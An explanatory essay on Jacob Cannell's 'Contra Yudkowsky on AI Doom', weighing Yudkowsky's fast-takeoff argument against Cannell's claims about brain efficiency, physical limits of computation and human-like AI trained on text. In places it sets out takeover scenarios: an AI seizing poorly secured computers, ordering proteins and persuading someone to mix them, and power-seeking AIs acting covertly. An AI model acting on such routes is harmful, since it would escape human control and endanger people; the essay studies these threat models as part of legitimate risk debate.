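# Jacob Cannell's "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom": the case from brain efficiency against a fast AI takeover

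## The argument for doom that Cannell set out to refute

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* is an essay by the engineer Jacob Cannell, posted in April 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It answers Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects AI to kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky started the forum and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Cannell's expertise is in neuroscience, deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks) and programming graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of that training. He also runs one of the larger markets for renting GPUs. He holds that the human brain already computes about as efficiently as any conventional machine practically could, so an AI of roughly human ability could not quickly improve a millionfold. He also holds that an AI trained on human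 writing will think in recognisably human ways, which removes Yudkowsky's reason for expecting its goals to be fatal to us by default.

Cannell wrote this short, combative essay for readers who already knew Yudkowsky's position, which has taken several forms since 2008. Some of those forms are harder to refute than the version Cannell presents.

### Yudkowsky's case from his own texts

The argument starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at intellectual work would also be better at designing such machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could do the same again, in a process called recursive self-improvement. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the likely speed of this process with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later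 reprinted them. "Foom" is their word for a fast takeoff, in which an AI goes from about human level to vastly superhuman in days or hours. Yudkowsky's range was a little wider, "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He pictured a small team with a few deep insights working in a basement and building a program that could rewrite itself.

Yudkowsky used compound interest to explain why an AI's self-improvement would be fast. An investor who spends the interest on a bond gains a fixed amount each year, so the total gain is y = mt, where m is the yearly return and t is the time. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, dy/dt = my, so y = e^(mt), an exponential. Human researchers improving computers are like the investor who spends the interest, because their brains stay the same while their machines get better. An AI that improves its own ability to make improvements is like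 the investor who buys more bonds. Yudkowsky claimed that such a loop either stalls, because each improvement yields too little to produce the next, or accelerates too fast for people to follow. Smooth growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect that. He did not claim that growth would match this exact curve, and he thought jumps and bottlenecks would defeat any attempt to calculate one.

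Yudkowsky gave further reasons to expect a fast takeoff. An AI could rent computers or seize poorly secured ones. Early human brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while a program might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Processors also run billions of steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. Hanson was not persuaded, because he thought most useful innovation consists of thousands of small insights spread over a large community. He cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s specifically to improve its own tools, but did not take over anything as a result. Hanson thought a local takeoff was unlikely, but possible and worth guarding against.

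This leaves open what such an AI would want. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post from the same debate, Yudkowsky called the unfriendly outcome the default. In his account, an AI at first patches itself haphazardly, and its values drift. Later it becomes clever enough to protect its values through every further change, so they stay wherever they have drifted. The post also describes the AI improving itself until it is close to the limits of the hardware it already runs on, which matters for judging Cannell's version of the argument.

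Cannell takes his main quotation from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 as an imaginary dialogue. The essay attacks people who use the brain's computing power to forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a human across most intellectual work. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, had put the brain at 10 trillion operations a second and so expected AGI around 2010. Yudkowsky answers that the computation needed for AGI falls as its builders learn more. He is confident that a skilled enough builder could make a mind equal to a human one with fewer arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second than the brain usefully performs, partly because a fast sequence of steps can imitate many slow parallel steps, while the reverse does not hold in general. Another reason he gives is that biology is wasteful, and he estimates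 that the brain's efficiency is about half a million times below the thermodynamic limit. He concedes that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the systems between them made him feel he had lost sight, in his debate with Hanson, of how well simple AI designs might generalise without tinkering for each field.

Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin*, published on 5 June 2022, is his fullest statement of why the outcome would be fatal, set out as a numbered list of reasons. He sets a low standard for success and would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing a billion people. He argues that machines aren't limited to human ability, since the program AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. A sufficiently capable system connected to the internet could affect the physical world by ordering proteins from a laboratory and persuading someone to mix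 them, as the first step towards building microscopic factories. He means this as a lower bound on what a superior intelligence could do. He also argues that training rewards behaviour without determining the goal behind it, and gives the example of evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction alone but produced descendants who invented contraception. Engineers normally correct such failures by trying again, but nobody would be left to do so after the first failure with a system able to kill everyone. One careful company can't solve the problem by choosing not to build such a system, because others would have the same capability within about two years.

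That list includes a sudden jump in ability as a likely development that would make matters worse. No step of the argument depends on a figure for the brain's efficiency. The conclusion has not softened since. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) built with anything like present methods.

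### Cannell's four assumptions

Cannell reduces all this to four background beliefs that he attributes to Yudkowsky. The first is that the brain is poor hardware, wasteful on measures such as energy use that determine how much intelligence a dollar can buy. The second is that the mind is poor software, a collection of separately evolved tricks, a view Cannell traces to the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. The third, which follows from the first two, is that both software and hardware can still be improved a great deal. The hardware gains would come from molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines proposed by Eric Drexler that would build things atom by atom and copy themselves. The fourth is that human minds occupy a tiny part of an enormous space of possible minds, so each new AI design is something like a random draw from that space.

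In the comments Cannell lays the same beliefs out as a sequence:

1. Someone builds an AGI slightly smarter than people.
2. It rewrites its own code into something much smarter, and repeats this until the software has no more to give.
3. It invents nanotechnology and with it makes far better hardware, without waiting years for chip factories.
4. It now commands more intelligence than all of humanity, and kills us.

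Cannell accepts the opening step and disputes the rest. In the argument, the AI can gain several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by rewriting code because mental software is bad, and nanotechnology can add more because the hardware is bad, both in brains and in the chips now approaching them. If the brain is close to the limit in both respects, there is "little to no room for recursive self improvement". Cannell thinks biology is nearly Pareto-optimal in its use of energy, meaning that a design can do better there only by doing worse somewhere else, such as in speed. The belief about alien minds is a separate premise, the argument's reason for expecting a powerful AI to be lethal. Without it, he writes, doom is no longer the default, however fast the takeoff.

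This is logically sound, because a scenario that needs every link fails when one breaks. Cannell told a critic that he only had to attack the weakest link. The two links do not matter equally for safety, though. He grants that a humanlike AI would not necessarily behave well, and remarks that AI is dangerous because humans are. A slower takeoff would remove Yudkowsky's quickest route to extinction but leave open whether doom needs a fast takeoff at all. One commenter proposed a fifth assumption missing from Cannell's list, that the transition happens too quickly for moderately capable AIs to help with safety research or defence. That is probably the best reason to care about speed.

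### Is it a fair reconstruction?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the items on efficiency and room for improvement were not assumptions of the argument, and that two of them were the same. In his view, better hardware at the atomic scale is one of many ways to get an AI much smarter than people. Others include faster clock speeds, genetic engineering, and size, since a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory". Humanity spends only a small fraction of its energy on running brains, and Habryka guessed that the output of one power plant would be enough for an AI that could disempower us.

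Cannell replied that a one-gigawatt power plant could run roughly a million GPUs, but he estimated that Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 high-end ones a year in 2023 and that the data centre would cost over a hundred billion dollars. It would produce the next generation of language model, and he did not believe that even 100,000 copies of that model could easily overpower humanity. In his experience of the GPU market, buying, renting or hacking more chips was too slow or too limited to provide even a tenfold increase in the time a foom allows.

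Cannell gave another commenter a calculation that better shows why he cares about efficiency. He supposed that matching one human brain takes 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts, and that an AI needs the equivalent of 10 billion brains to defeat a civilisation of that size. It would then need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, several times what humanity now consumes from all sources. If the hardware were a million times more efficient, it would need only 100,000 GPUs and 100 megawatts, the equivalent of a large data centre. On these numbers, the takeover would depend on gaining that millionfold efficiency. But the 10 billion is a guess, and a critic objected that it was at least five orders of magnitude too high. If it is reduced by that much, Cannell's own figures give a million GPUs and one gigawatt, which is Habryka's single power plant. The conclusion therefore depends on how much intelligence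 a takeover requires, which thermodynamics can't determine.

Yudkowsky's writings partly support both Habryka and Cannell. His 2013 technical report, which he announced in *New report*, centers on the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking power an AI gains by spending thinking power on its own improvement. He supposes there that an AI could gain a great deal from computers it already has or can quickly rent, with no new chip factories. That claim is about algorithms, and it supports Habryka. In the same report, the AI then builds nanotechnology and uses it to acquire vast computing resources, and full superintelligence probably follows if it has not already arrived. This is close to Cannell's sequence. Yudkowsky was less committed on timing than Cannell suggests, and allowed that the climb might take months or years as well as days or seconds. He did describe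 the scenario Cannell attacks, but the brain's hardware matters more in Cannell's version. Even the passage about wasted energy comes from an argument about when AGI will arrive and how much computation it needs. Cannell partly conceded this when Habryka pressed him, writing that once nanotechnology is out of the picture, the main crux seems to be how much slack remains in software and in the returns to scale.

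Cannell also made a narrower complaint about MIRI, that Yudkowsky had bet against neural networks by hiring people trained in mathematics and philosophy. Another commenter objected that these researchers were trying to state precisely what we would want from an AI of any design and what might prevent us from getting it, and were never trying to build one. Cannell largely agreed that MIRI had aimed for generality. He still thought it had missed a chance to study neural networks and the neuroscience of human values, and that Yudkowsky had plainly been sceptical of such networks. But he called the programme a reasonable bet for at least one team in case deep learning failed, which leaves little of his original charge.

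### What Cannell does not claim

Cannell agrees that AI is the dominant risk humanity faces. Readers who stop at the opening paragraphs of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* could easily miss this and conclude that he thinks AI is safe. In the comments he puts the probability of doom at perhaps 5 to 10 percent and Yudkowsky's estimate at above 50 percent, though Yudkowsky's own wording in *AGI ruin* is closer to certainty. When a commenter argued that even a small chance of extinction would justify the same precautions, Cannell was sympathetic and said that the gap between the two estimates did not obviously lead to different policies. Several readers complained, with some justice, that he should have put all this at the top.

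Cannell expects AIs to become much smarter than people, mainly because they will run faster on far more power. He expects those that seek power against our wishes to work covertly. He argues that killing everyone would not serve them, since human bodies are efficient general-purpose robots and would stay useful to the economy long after software had taken the better-paid intellectual work. One commenter replied that he did not want to end his days as an AI's robot. Cannell thinks that if AI does cause our extinction, it will probably do so by slowly outcompeting us. He tells his readers that they will probably die when they can no longer afford the technology that would have kept them alive.

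## Is the human brain close to the physical limits of computation?

Yudkowsky thinks the brain falls short of the thermodynamic limit by a factor of half a million. He compares it with ATP synthase, the enzyme that produces cells' fuel, which he says may be close to 100 percent efficient after more than 1.5 billion years of evolution. A nerve cell signals by letting ions (charged atoms) flow through its membrane, and must then pump thousands of them back along every stretch of fibre before it can fire again. His argument, which Cannell quotes in full in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, contains no calculation. Cannell replied that Yudkowsky was "completely out of his depth". He relied on his own earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency*, which estimates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

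### The least energy a bit can cost

The limit in question goes back to a 1961 paper by the physicist Rolf Landauer. To erase a bit is to force it into a known state whichever of its two states it was in before, so that two possibilities become one. Physical laws conserve information, so the lost possibility has to reappear in the surroundings, as heat. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At body temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules, or 0.02 electronvolts (eV), one electronvolt being the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt.

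Cannell thinks no useful computer can work at the Landauer limit, because random heat would keep flipping its bits. Heat flips a bit held by an energy barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(-E/kT). At room temperature that is almost one half for 0.02 eV, about 2 percent for 0.1 eV and about 2 in 10^17 for 1 eV. Cannell gives a lower error rate for 1 eV, 1 in 10^25, which would mean about two faults a month in a 2021 GPU. Under the simple formula, the barrier would have to be about 1.5 eV to reach that rate, but the difference is small on the scale of this dispute. He uses 1 eV for a reliable bit, some 50 times the Landauer limit, and 0.1 eV for a bit in a system that tolerates errors.

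### Cannell's energy budget for the brain

The largest and most disputed item is wiring. Cannell treats any wire, copper or nerve fibre, as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, roughly the size of a molecule. Each tile must copy the bit to its neighbour, and each copy costs about 1 eV, which he rounds to 10^-19 joules. Over a millimetre that adds up to 100 femtojoules per bit (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), or 10 at the lower reliability. Real chip wires do use between 10 and 100. The brain has about a million kilometres of fibre, or 10^18 nanometres, and Cannell assumes an average traffic of 10 bits a second:

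10^18 nm × 10 bits/s × 10^-19 J = 1 watt

With fewer bits or less reliable ones, it could be 0.1 watts.

The other item is the synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to the next. Cannell thinks it does much the same job as a connection in an artificial neural network, which multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength. The brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, each active about once every two seconds, which makes 10^14 operations a second, or 10^15 if each counts as ten elementary steps. A synapse multiplies in analog, representing the result as an amount of charge. The noise grows with the square root of the number of charge carriers, so a precision of b bits takes about 2^(2b) carriers. For 8 bits that is 65,536, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. The brain works at about 70 millivolts, so each carrier uses a little under 0.1 eV and one multiplication takes at least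 6,000 eV, or about 10^-15 joules. All the synapses together then need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

Wiring and synapses together therefore require 0.2 to 2 watts, while Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts (20 in one comment). The 10-watt figure is 5 to 50 times the requirement, though much of that gap could come from the estimates used as inputs. His figure of 100,000 has some independent support, since about that many ions cross the receiving membrane in a typical transmission.

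The brain also saves energy by storing each connection's strength in the synapse that uses it, so only the outputs of nerve cells travel far. A GPU keeps the connection strengths in separate memory chips about 3 centimetres away. By Cannell's figure for the energy used by wires, fetching a brain's worth of them (10^15 bits) once would take 3 kilojoules, so doing it a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts.

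Cannell assumes 8-bit precision, but he cites measurements that put the average precision of synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, at about 5 bits. By his formula, a 5-bit multiplication needs 1/64 as many carriers as an 8-bit one. He answers that the precise synapses dominate the average energy use, because energy use rises so steeply with precision, and that learning seems to need 5 to 8 bits. Even if he is wrong about this, his total would still be about a watt or more as long as the wires need a watt, so his estimate depends mostly on the model of a wire as a row of tiles.

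In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a follow-up posted the same month, Cannell offers a quicker check. If the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, each operation uses 10^-13 joules, or about 620,000 eV. An operation a million times more efficient would use about 0.6 eV, which Cannell rounds to 1. That is less energy than he allows for one reliable bit, and it would have to cover a whole multiplication, including memory access and wiring.

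Cannell accepts that the brain is about a million times slower than a digital computer, but he thinks its slowness is also energy-efficient. Equivalent hardware that drew 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second would draw 10 megawatts at a billion. Shrinking the brain would shorten the wires but concentrate the heat, and Cannell calculated that a brain a tenth of its present width would settle at around 1,180 kelvin. A commenter objected that the calculation assumes heat escapes only by radiation, whereas brains have blood to cool them and chips have heatsinks. Cannell replied that he had meant the figure only as a starting point and that the matter wasn't central to his case.

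### Physics or engineering

The first long reply was *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil. It accepts the Landauer limit but disputes nearly everything Cannell adds to it.

The factor of 50 for reliability is not a universal law. A tall energy barrier does protect a bit, but physics allows the machine to recover most of the barrier's energy when it erases the bit. DaemonicSigil pointed out that Michael Frank, a specialist in low-energy computing whom Cannell cites, makes this point one section after the passage Cannell used. Cannell answered that the bare kT ln 2 applies only to an erasure that takes infinitely long or fails half the time, and that Landauer had analysed several sources of error. DaemonicSigil replied that Landauer had shown this only for one way of erasing one kind of bit, then worked through the mathematics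 and found that an energy of the order of kT is enough for highly reliable erasure.

The objection about analog arithmetic involves far larger numbers. A computer does not have to multiply by counting charge carriers. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes a minimum of about 0.32 eV, compared with Cannell's figure of 6,000 eV. Cannell called this nonsense because it leaves out the circuit. By his reading of the engineering literature, a digital device that did everything a synapse does would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors. Each transistor would use at least 1 eV, and its connections would use several times more. Digital would then take at least as much energy as analog, provided that every transistor dissipates all the energy it uses.

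Finally, moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had already acknowledged that light can carry signals almost without loss, but its wavelength is about a thousand times too large for the fine wiring inside a chip. He also dismissed superconducting wires as impractical. DaemonicSigil found this odd because some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and in any case took it to be a claim about what engineers can build.

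The competing figures are easier to compare when each is measured against the energy the brain uses per synaptic operation, assuming 10^14 operations per second on 10 watts.

| | Energy per operation | Factor below the brain |
|---|---|---|
| The brain | 620,000 eV | 1 |
| Cannell's minimum for 8-bit analog multiplication, without wiring | 6,000 eV | about 100 |
| Yudkowsky's half-million | 1.2 eV | 500,000 |
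| DaemonicSigil's minimum for 8-bit digital multiplication | 0.32 eV | about 2 million |
| Landauer limit for a single bit | 0.02 eV | about 30 million |

If the brain performs ten times as many operations a second, it uses a tenth as much energy on each, and DaemonicSigil's factor falls from 2 million to 200,000. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million lies between the two. So if "thermodynamic limit" has its usual meaning in physics, his estimate is reasonable, and Cannell was wrong to treat it as a beginner's mistake.

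Cannell replies that he meant the limit for conventional computers, which turn their signal energy into heat, as all brains and commercial chips do. He agrees that a reversible computer, which would recover that energy, could in principle beat the brain. When a commenter told him that his shorthand was misleading unless he specified conventional computers, he called the criticism fair and said he should at least write "limits for conventional computation". He thought that was enough, arguing that someone who calculates that next week's bomb test will not ignite the atmosphere doesn't have to prove that no future technology ever could.

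He also thinks Yudkowsky must have had conventional machines in mind, since the energy needed to pump ions along a fibre is irrelevant to a comparison with a machine whose wires lose no energy. The follow-up post argues that either Yudkowsky mistakenly thinks the brain is badly organised even for a conventional computer, or he is comparing it with hypothetical reversible machines, in which case the figure is little evidence of how well evolution optimised the brain. The second half of this argument is right, and it weakens Yudkowsky's use of the figure as evidence that biology is sloppy. The first half depends on whether Cannell's budget is correct.

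### Ten thousand molecules per spike

Yudkowsky responded in the comments on a post that offered a prize for checking Cannell's work. He had skimmed *Brain Efficiency* without working through its numbers, but his objection didn't depend on them. When a synapse passes on one spike, it releases about 10,000 molecules and thousands of ions flow through the membrane. The cell must then collect the molecules and pump the ions back. Each of these steps is irreversible, so he doubted that the process could be within even a factor of a thousand of the physical limit.

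Cannell replied that with each spike a synapse reads its stored strength, multiplies, sends the result on and adjusts the strength, and that an ideal conventional circuit would need about 100,000 elementary steps to do the same. Yudkowsky answered that this did not explain why the work should take 10,000 redundant molecules. Cannell's essay does explain it: a synapse that signals by quantity can reduce its noise only by using more carriers, so the extra molecules make it more precise. This explains well why such an analog device uses so much energy, but it doesn't show that thinking requires one. Yudkowsky did withdraw a related complaint, that the same calculation would make GPUs as efficient as brains. Cannell pointed out that a GPU would use about a kilowatt just to fetch the connection strengths, a hundred times the power the whole brain uses.

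Another commenter raised a more difficult objection, that synaptic operations are the wrong thing to count. Simulating the gas in a container might take 10^15 calculations a second, but nobody would say that the gas performs them. Cannell considers this a question about software, because we can state what a chip can do without knowing how well its owner uses it. But changing the unit changes the answer enormously. In a 2021 energy audit of the human cortex, the neuroscientists William Levy and Victoria Calvert measured a neuron's work in bits of information and found that it used about 10^8 times the minimum possible energy. They also attributed 35 times as much energy to communication as to computation, which fits Cannell's view that wiring uses most of the energy.

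### The prize contest

The prize was Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's idea. He admired *Brain Efficiency* and was puzzled that so few people had discussed it. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he promised to reward anyone who moved the technical debate forward, whichever side they took. DaemonicSigil's first post had not impressed him, because he thought it fell back on exotic machines that Cannell had explicitly set aside, but the argument about ordinary wires changed his mind.

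Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles. If the voltage on a 100-micrometre wire inside a chip rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises everywhere practically at once. Landauer's minimum energy loss applies when two independent bits are forced to match, which reduces four possible combinations to two. Neighbouring stretches of this wire were never independent, so the whole wire holds one bit, and there is no copying from tile to tile that would use energy. Cannell maintained that noise builds up at every nanometre and would quickly destroy the bit unless each step erased the noise. Byrnes said he would remain sceptical until someone derived that from the standard formulas for electrical noise.

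Byrnes had an explanation for why the tiles nevertheless predicted the energy use of real wires so well. Charging a wire costs ½CV², where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes up per volt) and V is the voltage. A transistor needs a voltage well above the thermal noise to switch cleanly, and chips send that same voltage down their wires, which don't need it. With the usual transistor voltage, the formula gives roughly Cannell's result. The agreement thus reflects a design habit, though one that is hard to change. A tenfold cut in voltage would reduce the loss a hundredfold, and at a conference in 2013 Byrnes had heard several proposals for making such a cut, including tiny mechanical switches and miniature voltage converters. All seemed sound in principle, but none was ready for use.

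Ege Erdil, who had pressed both sides to state exactly where they disagreed, suggested testing the supposed minimum on a real cable, though he doubted that a cable would fall below it. A user called spxtr, whose field is nanoelectronics, did the calculation for 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable. If one watt goes in at 5 gigahertz, a little under a tenth of a watt comes out, based on the manufacturer's stated loss. Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel then allows about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the lost power by that rate and by the cable's length gives between 0.05 and 0.06 femtojoules of heat per bit per millimetre. Cannell's lowest figure was 10 femtojoules, nearly 200 times more.

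The cable is far too thick to fit inside a chip, and the calculation leaves out the electronics at either end, which would have to be elaborate to approach Shannon's limit. But Cannell had presented his figure as following from a law of physics, so one counterexample is enough to refute that claim. In spxtr's view, chip wires use 10 to 100 femtojoules because of many engineering constraints, none of which sets a theoretical minimum.

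*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* announced the results in July 2023. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Erdil and spxtr received $150 each, part of it from Cannell. The organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, said he was now much more sceptical. He thought the tile model "likely invalid" but still found much of what Cannell says about design trade-offs sensible. Byrnes wrote in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that he had never thought the dispute directly mattered for the risk from AI.

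### Machines that might beat the brain

If physical law doesn't set the limit, the question is what engineers can build, and how soon. In 2023 Cannell described reversible computing as, to a first approximation, the work of one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. A reversible computer must avoid erasing anything during a calculation, so it has to keep or undo every intermediate result. It also tends to be larger and slower than a conventional chip, and it has no low-energy way to clear away errors. Cannell expected reversible computing to matter eventually, perhaps by the late 2040s.

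The field has since grown. Frank joined a start-up, Vaire Computing, which planned to make its first test chip in 2025 and a processor for running AI models in 2027. The company hoped to cut energy use 4,000-fold in ten to fifteen years. Cannell estimates that a GPU uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain for similar raw throughput, so a saving on that scale would make the hardware about a hundred times as energy-efficient as the brain. This is a company's plan, though, and even on schedule the saving would not arrive until the 2030s.

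Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout by putting memory and processing in the same place. Cannell expects them to bring the energy use of a humanlike AI down to roughly the brain's own, but not far below it. They were still far from that in April 2024, when Intel announced Hala Point, then the largest such system. It had 1.15 billion artificial neurons and drew up to 2,600 watts, whereas the brain has some 80 billion neurons and uses 10 watts, although the artificial ones can run faster. Optical wiring inside chips might help sooner. Byrnes pointed to a research group at Berkeley that saw a way to reach about 6,000 eV per bit from end to end, whatever the distance. Cannell guessed that replacing every connection longer than a tenth of a millimetre with an optical one would halve the energy lost in the wiring.

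### The version that survives

Cannell's strongest evidence now is the history of chips, which doesn't depend on a theory of wires. He argues that if ordinary hardware could easily be a million times more efficient than the brain, chips should have overtaken the brain before transistors neared the limits of shrinking. He cites a detailed model by Ralph Cavin and colleagues in which the last conventional chips are at most about three times as energy-efficient as those of 2021. This evidence covers only one technology, so it would not apply to chips with a new kind of switch or a lower wire voltage. But both are hard research problems that nobody had solved at scale when he wrote.

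Cannell has good grounds for saying that a machine built from the kinds of parts we know how to make, and performing the brain's own synaptic operations at the brain's own speed, probably could not run on much less than a watt. This engineering claim is enough to make a sudden millionfold gain in the energy efficiency of such hardware very unlikely, but he has not shown that physics forbids it. The claim also does not restrict a machine that uses more power, or one that reaches the same conclusions with fewer operations. Whether the second kind is possible depends on how well the brain uses its operations, which cannot be inferred from the Landauer limit.

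## Will human-level AI resemble the brain and the human mind?

How well the brain uses its operations depends on its software, and *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* contrasts two theories of what that software is. Tooby and Cosmides's theory, evolved modularity, is that the mind is a collection of specialised mechanisms that natural selection shaped for particular tasks, such as recognising faces. Cannell holds the universal learning hypothesis, that the brain is one general learning system. On this view, genes supply the learning machinery, some basic rewards and a rough layout, and training supplies nearly everything else.

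Cannell thinks intelligence comes from a fairly simple algorithm that approximates Bayesian inference (revising beliefs in proportion to the evidence). Evolution found it several times, and AI researchers had worked out much of it by the 1990s, but training it takes a lot of computation. In his view, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and about ten times as much training was enough to produce language. A larger brain contributed a factor of three, a longer childhood another three, and small adjustments the rest. He therefore rejects evolved modularity, which he reads as the view that humans are exceptional because evolution recently added some ingredient that other primates lack, and that we have only a crude early version of it. If that were true, a designer who understood the ingredient could improve on it enormously and would gain little by copying the brain.

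Yudkowsky holds something like the view Cannell attributes to him. In a 2023 podcast he argued that humans are not fully general minds, because if we were, we would be as good at programming as at throwing things. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, answers that evolution gave us a learning process and only biased it towards the skills our ancestors needed. But even if the brain evolved to be modular, engineers could still learn from it. Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, wrote that understanding the human-like intelligences that already exist would be extraordinarily useful to anyone who wants to build them.

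Some of the best evidence for universal learning comes from an experiment on ferrets that Jitendra Sharma and colleagues published in 2000. They rerouted nerves from the eye to the region that normally handles hearing. That region developed the response patterns of a visual region and worked as one, though less well than the original. Some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening for echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in regions that sighted people use for vision. The evidence against universal learning is that each region does the same job in nearly everyone, and damage to one can remove a single ability, such as recognising faces. Cannell's explanation is that a region learns whatever work its position suits it for, so the one nearest the input from the eyes becomes visual, and that damage to a region destroys what it has learned. This explains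 the layout fairly well, but is less good at explaining why people often recover only part of what they have lost.

AI provides another kind of evidence. Today's language models are transformers, a type of network that engineers designed for text. Pope points out that almost the same design also learns to recognise images, process audio and navigate games. When a commenter asked Cannell how the success of OpenAI's GPT models could prove the universal learning theory, he replied that the theory had predicted a simple architecture would reach human ability with enough computation. He added that the models' success ruled out theories in which intelligence needs many complex innate algorithms. He is right that intelligence doesn't need them, but evolution may still have built some into us, since there could be more than one way to reach the same ability.

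### A human lifetime as a training run

If the mind comes mostly from learning, a person's upbringing can be treated as a training run, and the compute it uses can be estimated. Cannell takes 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, and arrives at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, which implies that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. If evolution had supplied most of the mind, this estimate would leave out most of the computation that produced it.

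Carlsmith (2020) made an independent estimate that agrees with Cannell's. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, he consulted more than 30 experts and found figures between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP a second plausible. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. Thirty years at 10^15 FLOP a second comes to about 10^24 FLOP, in the middle of Cannell's range, although Carlsmith's full range gives 10^22 to 10^26. He warned that the science was far from settled and that the most efficient way to perform the brain's tasks might not resemble how the brain performs them.

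Cannell also estimates that a person gets about 10 billion tokens of experience in 30 years, a token being a word or part of one. He bases this on the brain's "clock rate" of about a hundred cycles a second, which he thinks supports thought at around 10 tokens a second. He estimates that GPT-3 trained on about 50 times as much, and GPT-4 perhaps on a thousand times as much. The same amount of computation can train a brain-sized network for one lifetime or a network a hundred times smaller for far longer, and AI companies had chosen the smaller network. Cannell thinks this choice affects the kind of mind that results. GPT-4 had far more knowledge than any person but seemed worse than a human expert at reasoning through something new.

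Cannell therefore predicted that AGI would need "GPT4 -ish levels of training compute" and superintelligence far more. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the top of his range for the brain, yet he thought it fell short of human level. He suggested that memory traffic was one likely reason. The brain moves 10^23 to 10^25 bytes in a lifetime, while a GPU moves data a hundred to a thousand times more slowly than it calculates, so on this measure GPT-4 had received much less training than a person. That may well be true, but it makes the prediction harder to test. The lifetime estimate already spans a factor of a hundred, and if a model matches the brain on one measure but still falls short of human level, a defender of the prediction can always say it lacked the other.

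Companies have since trained much larger models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used in AI, estimates that Grok-3 was the first to exceed 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. According to Epoch AI, the largest run of known size is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 25 times GPT-4. Outside guesses for the biggest models of 2026 are a little above 10^27. But progress required less computation than the largest runs suggest. Epoch AI points out in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

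The strongest models of late 2026 complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Whether they count as AGI depends on how much weight one gives their remaining gaps. If they do, Cannell was right to within a factor of about fifty. That is good for a forecast made in 2023, when others supposed that a human-level AI might take 10^28 FLOP. One commenter on his post called that figure "quite optimistic".

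The same history counts against the simplest form of Cannell's theory, in which intelligence is proportional to the computation used in training. GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks. Epoch AI estimates that new training methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the computation. Cannell had allowed for some of this by writing that current models might not be on the final scaling curve. A tenfold reduction is far short of a millionfold one, but it came from better methods, which is where Yudkowsky had said to look for improvements.

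### Minds copied from text

Yudkowsky thinks the space of possible minds is so wide that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Cannell replies that the width of the space is irrelevant because of how people build these systems.

Cannell bases his argument on distillation, a standard technique for copying a neural network that works even when engineers can't look inside it. They train a second network to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and given enough examples, it becomes a partial copy of the original. Cannell treats human brains as neural networks and the internet as a huge record of their inputs and outputs. A model that learns to predict internet text is therefore partly copying the people who wrote it. He says this view led to the correct prediction, well in advance, that language models would share our biases and limitations. GPT-4 could write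 poems and code but struggled to multiply large numbers, as we do, and it was susceptible to flattery.

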